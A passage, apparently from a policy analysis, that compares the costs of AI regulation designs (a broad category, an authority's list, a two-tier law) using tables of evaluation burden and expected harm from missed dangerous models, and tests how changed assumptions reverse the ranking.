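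- A two-tier law requires light reports on 40 models and full evaluations of the 12 that look most worrying. It misses one dangerous model.

| Rule | Burden | Cost of deciding | Harm from missed models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad category | 40 × 20 = 800 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| List | 8 × 20 = 160 | 20 × 5 = 100 | 3H | 260 + 3H |
| Two tiers | (40 × 1) + (12 × 20) = 280 | 0 | H | 280 + H |

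The list has the lowest total if H is below 10, because the 20 units it saves outweigh the two extra models it misses. Two tiers have the lowest total when H is between 10 and 520. Above 520, the broad category has the lowest total, because one missed model adds more than the category's extra evaluations. If H is 100, the totals are 380 for two tiers, 560 for the list and 800 for the broad category.

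Having no law would leave all ten dangerous models alone, for a loss of 10H. When H is below 10, that is less than 100 units, so having no law is better than the list. Two tiers become better than no law when H reaches about 31. On these figures, the list is never the best of the four options.

H can be converted into money by valuing a unit at $50,000, so that a full evaluation costs $1 million and an H of 520 is $26 million. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes damage of more than $1 billion. If a missed model would cause either $1 billion of damage or none, H reaches $26 million when the chance of catastrophe is 2.6 percent. Two tiers would cost the least if the chance were between about 0.16 and 2.6 percent, and the broad category would cost the least if it were higher. Experts disagree about such probabilities by far more than the width of that range, so the calculation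 can't settle the choice by itself, but it does show how likely someone who favours a broad category has to believe a catastrophe is.

The formula also adds up costs and harms that fall on different people. Developers pay for evaluations, taxpayers usually pay for the authority's screening, and almost anyone might suffer the harm. A law with the lowest total could still bankrupt several small companies, which is a reason to consider cut-offs or subsidies separately.

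### Assumptions that reverse the ranking

The next table changes one assumption at a time and compares only the three laws.

| Changed assumption | List | Two tiers | Broad category | Cheapest law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 260 + 3H | 280 + H | 800 | List below H = 10, two tiers up to 520, then broad |
| Full evaluations cost 5 | 140 + 3H | 100 + H | 200 | Two tiers below 100, then broad |
| Light reports cost 5, including officials' time | 260 + 3H | 440 + H | 800 | List below 90, two tiers up to 360, then broad |
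| Light reports fail to reveal three more dangerous models | 260 + 3H | 280 + 4H | 800 | List below 180, then broad |
| The authority takes 25 weeks to list a model | 260 + 6.4H | 280 + H | 800 | List below about 4, two tiers up to 520, then broad |
| Evaluators can complete only 15 full evaluations | 260 + 3H | 280 + H | 300 + 6.25H | List below 10, then two tiers |

Cheaper evaluations would lower compliance costs most under the broad category, which requires the most evaluations. If AI agents could run reliable tests at a quarter of the present cost, lawmakers could require evaluations of every model above a low threshold without imposing much burden. But if testing for the important dangers required long trials with human experts, evaluations would become more expensive, and two tiers would remain the cheapest option in a wider range of cases.

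The two-tier law depends heavily on its light reports. If they miss three more of the dangerous models, the law costs more than the list at every value of H. A short form covering only a model's size and purpose could easily miss a small model trained on biological data. Adding questions about sensitive training data or a few inexpensive safety tests would raise the cost of each report, but the third row shows that two tiers can still be cheapest over a wide range even if that cost rises fivefold.

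The 25 weeks come from the faster version of the Model C example. If harm builds up evenly over a year, the seven dangerous models the authority eventually lists do as much damage before they are listed as about 3.4 models missed all year. Adding the three it never finds brings the total to 6.4H. A faster authority would reduce this harm, but it would need more staff or have to act on weaker evidence.

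A shortage of evaluators changes the result most when H is high. The broad category calls for 40 full evaluations. If evaluators can complete only 15 and choose the models at random, they will miss an average of 6.25 of the ten dangerous ones. The two-tier law needs 12 evaluations and uses the light reports to choose which models get them. With this shortage, it costs less than the broad category even if a missed model would be catastrophic. Lawmakers who fear catastrophe therefore can't reduce the danger just by widening the category. They also have to pay for more evaluators or give the existing ones a way to choose which models to examine first.
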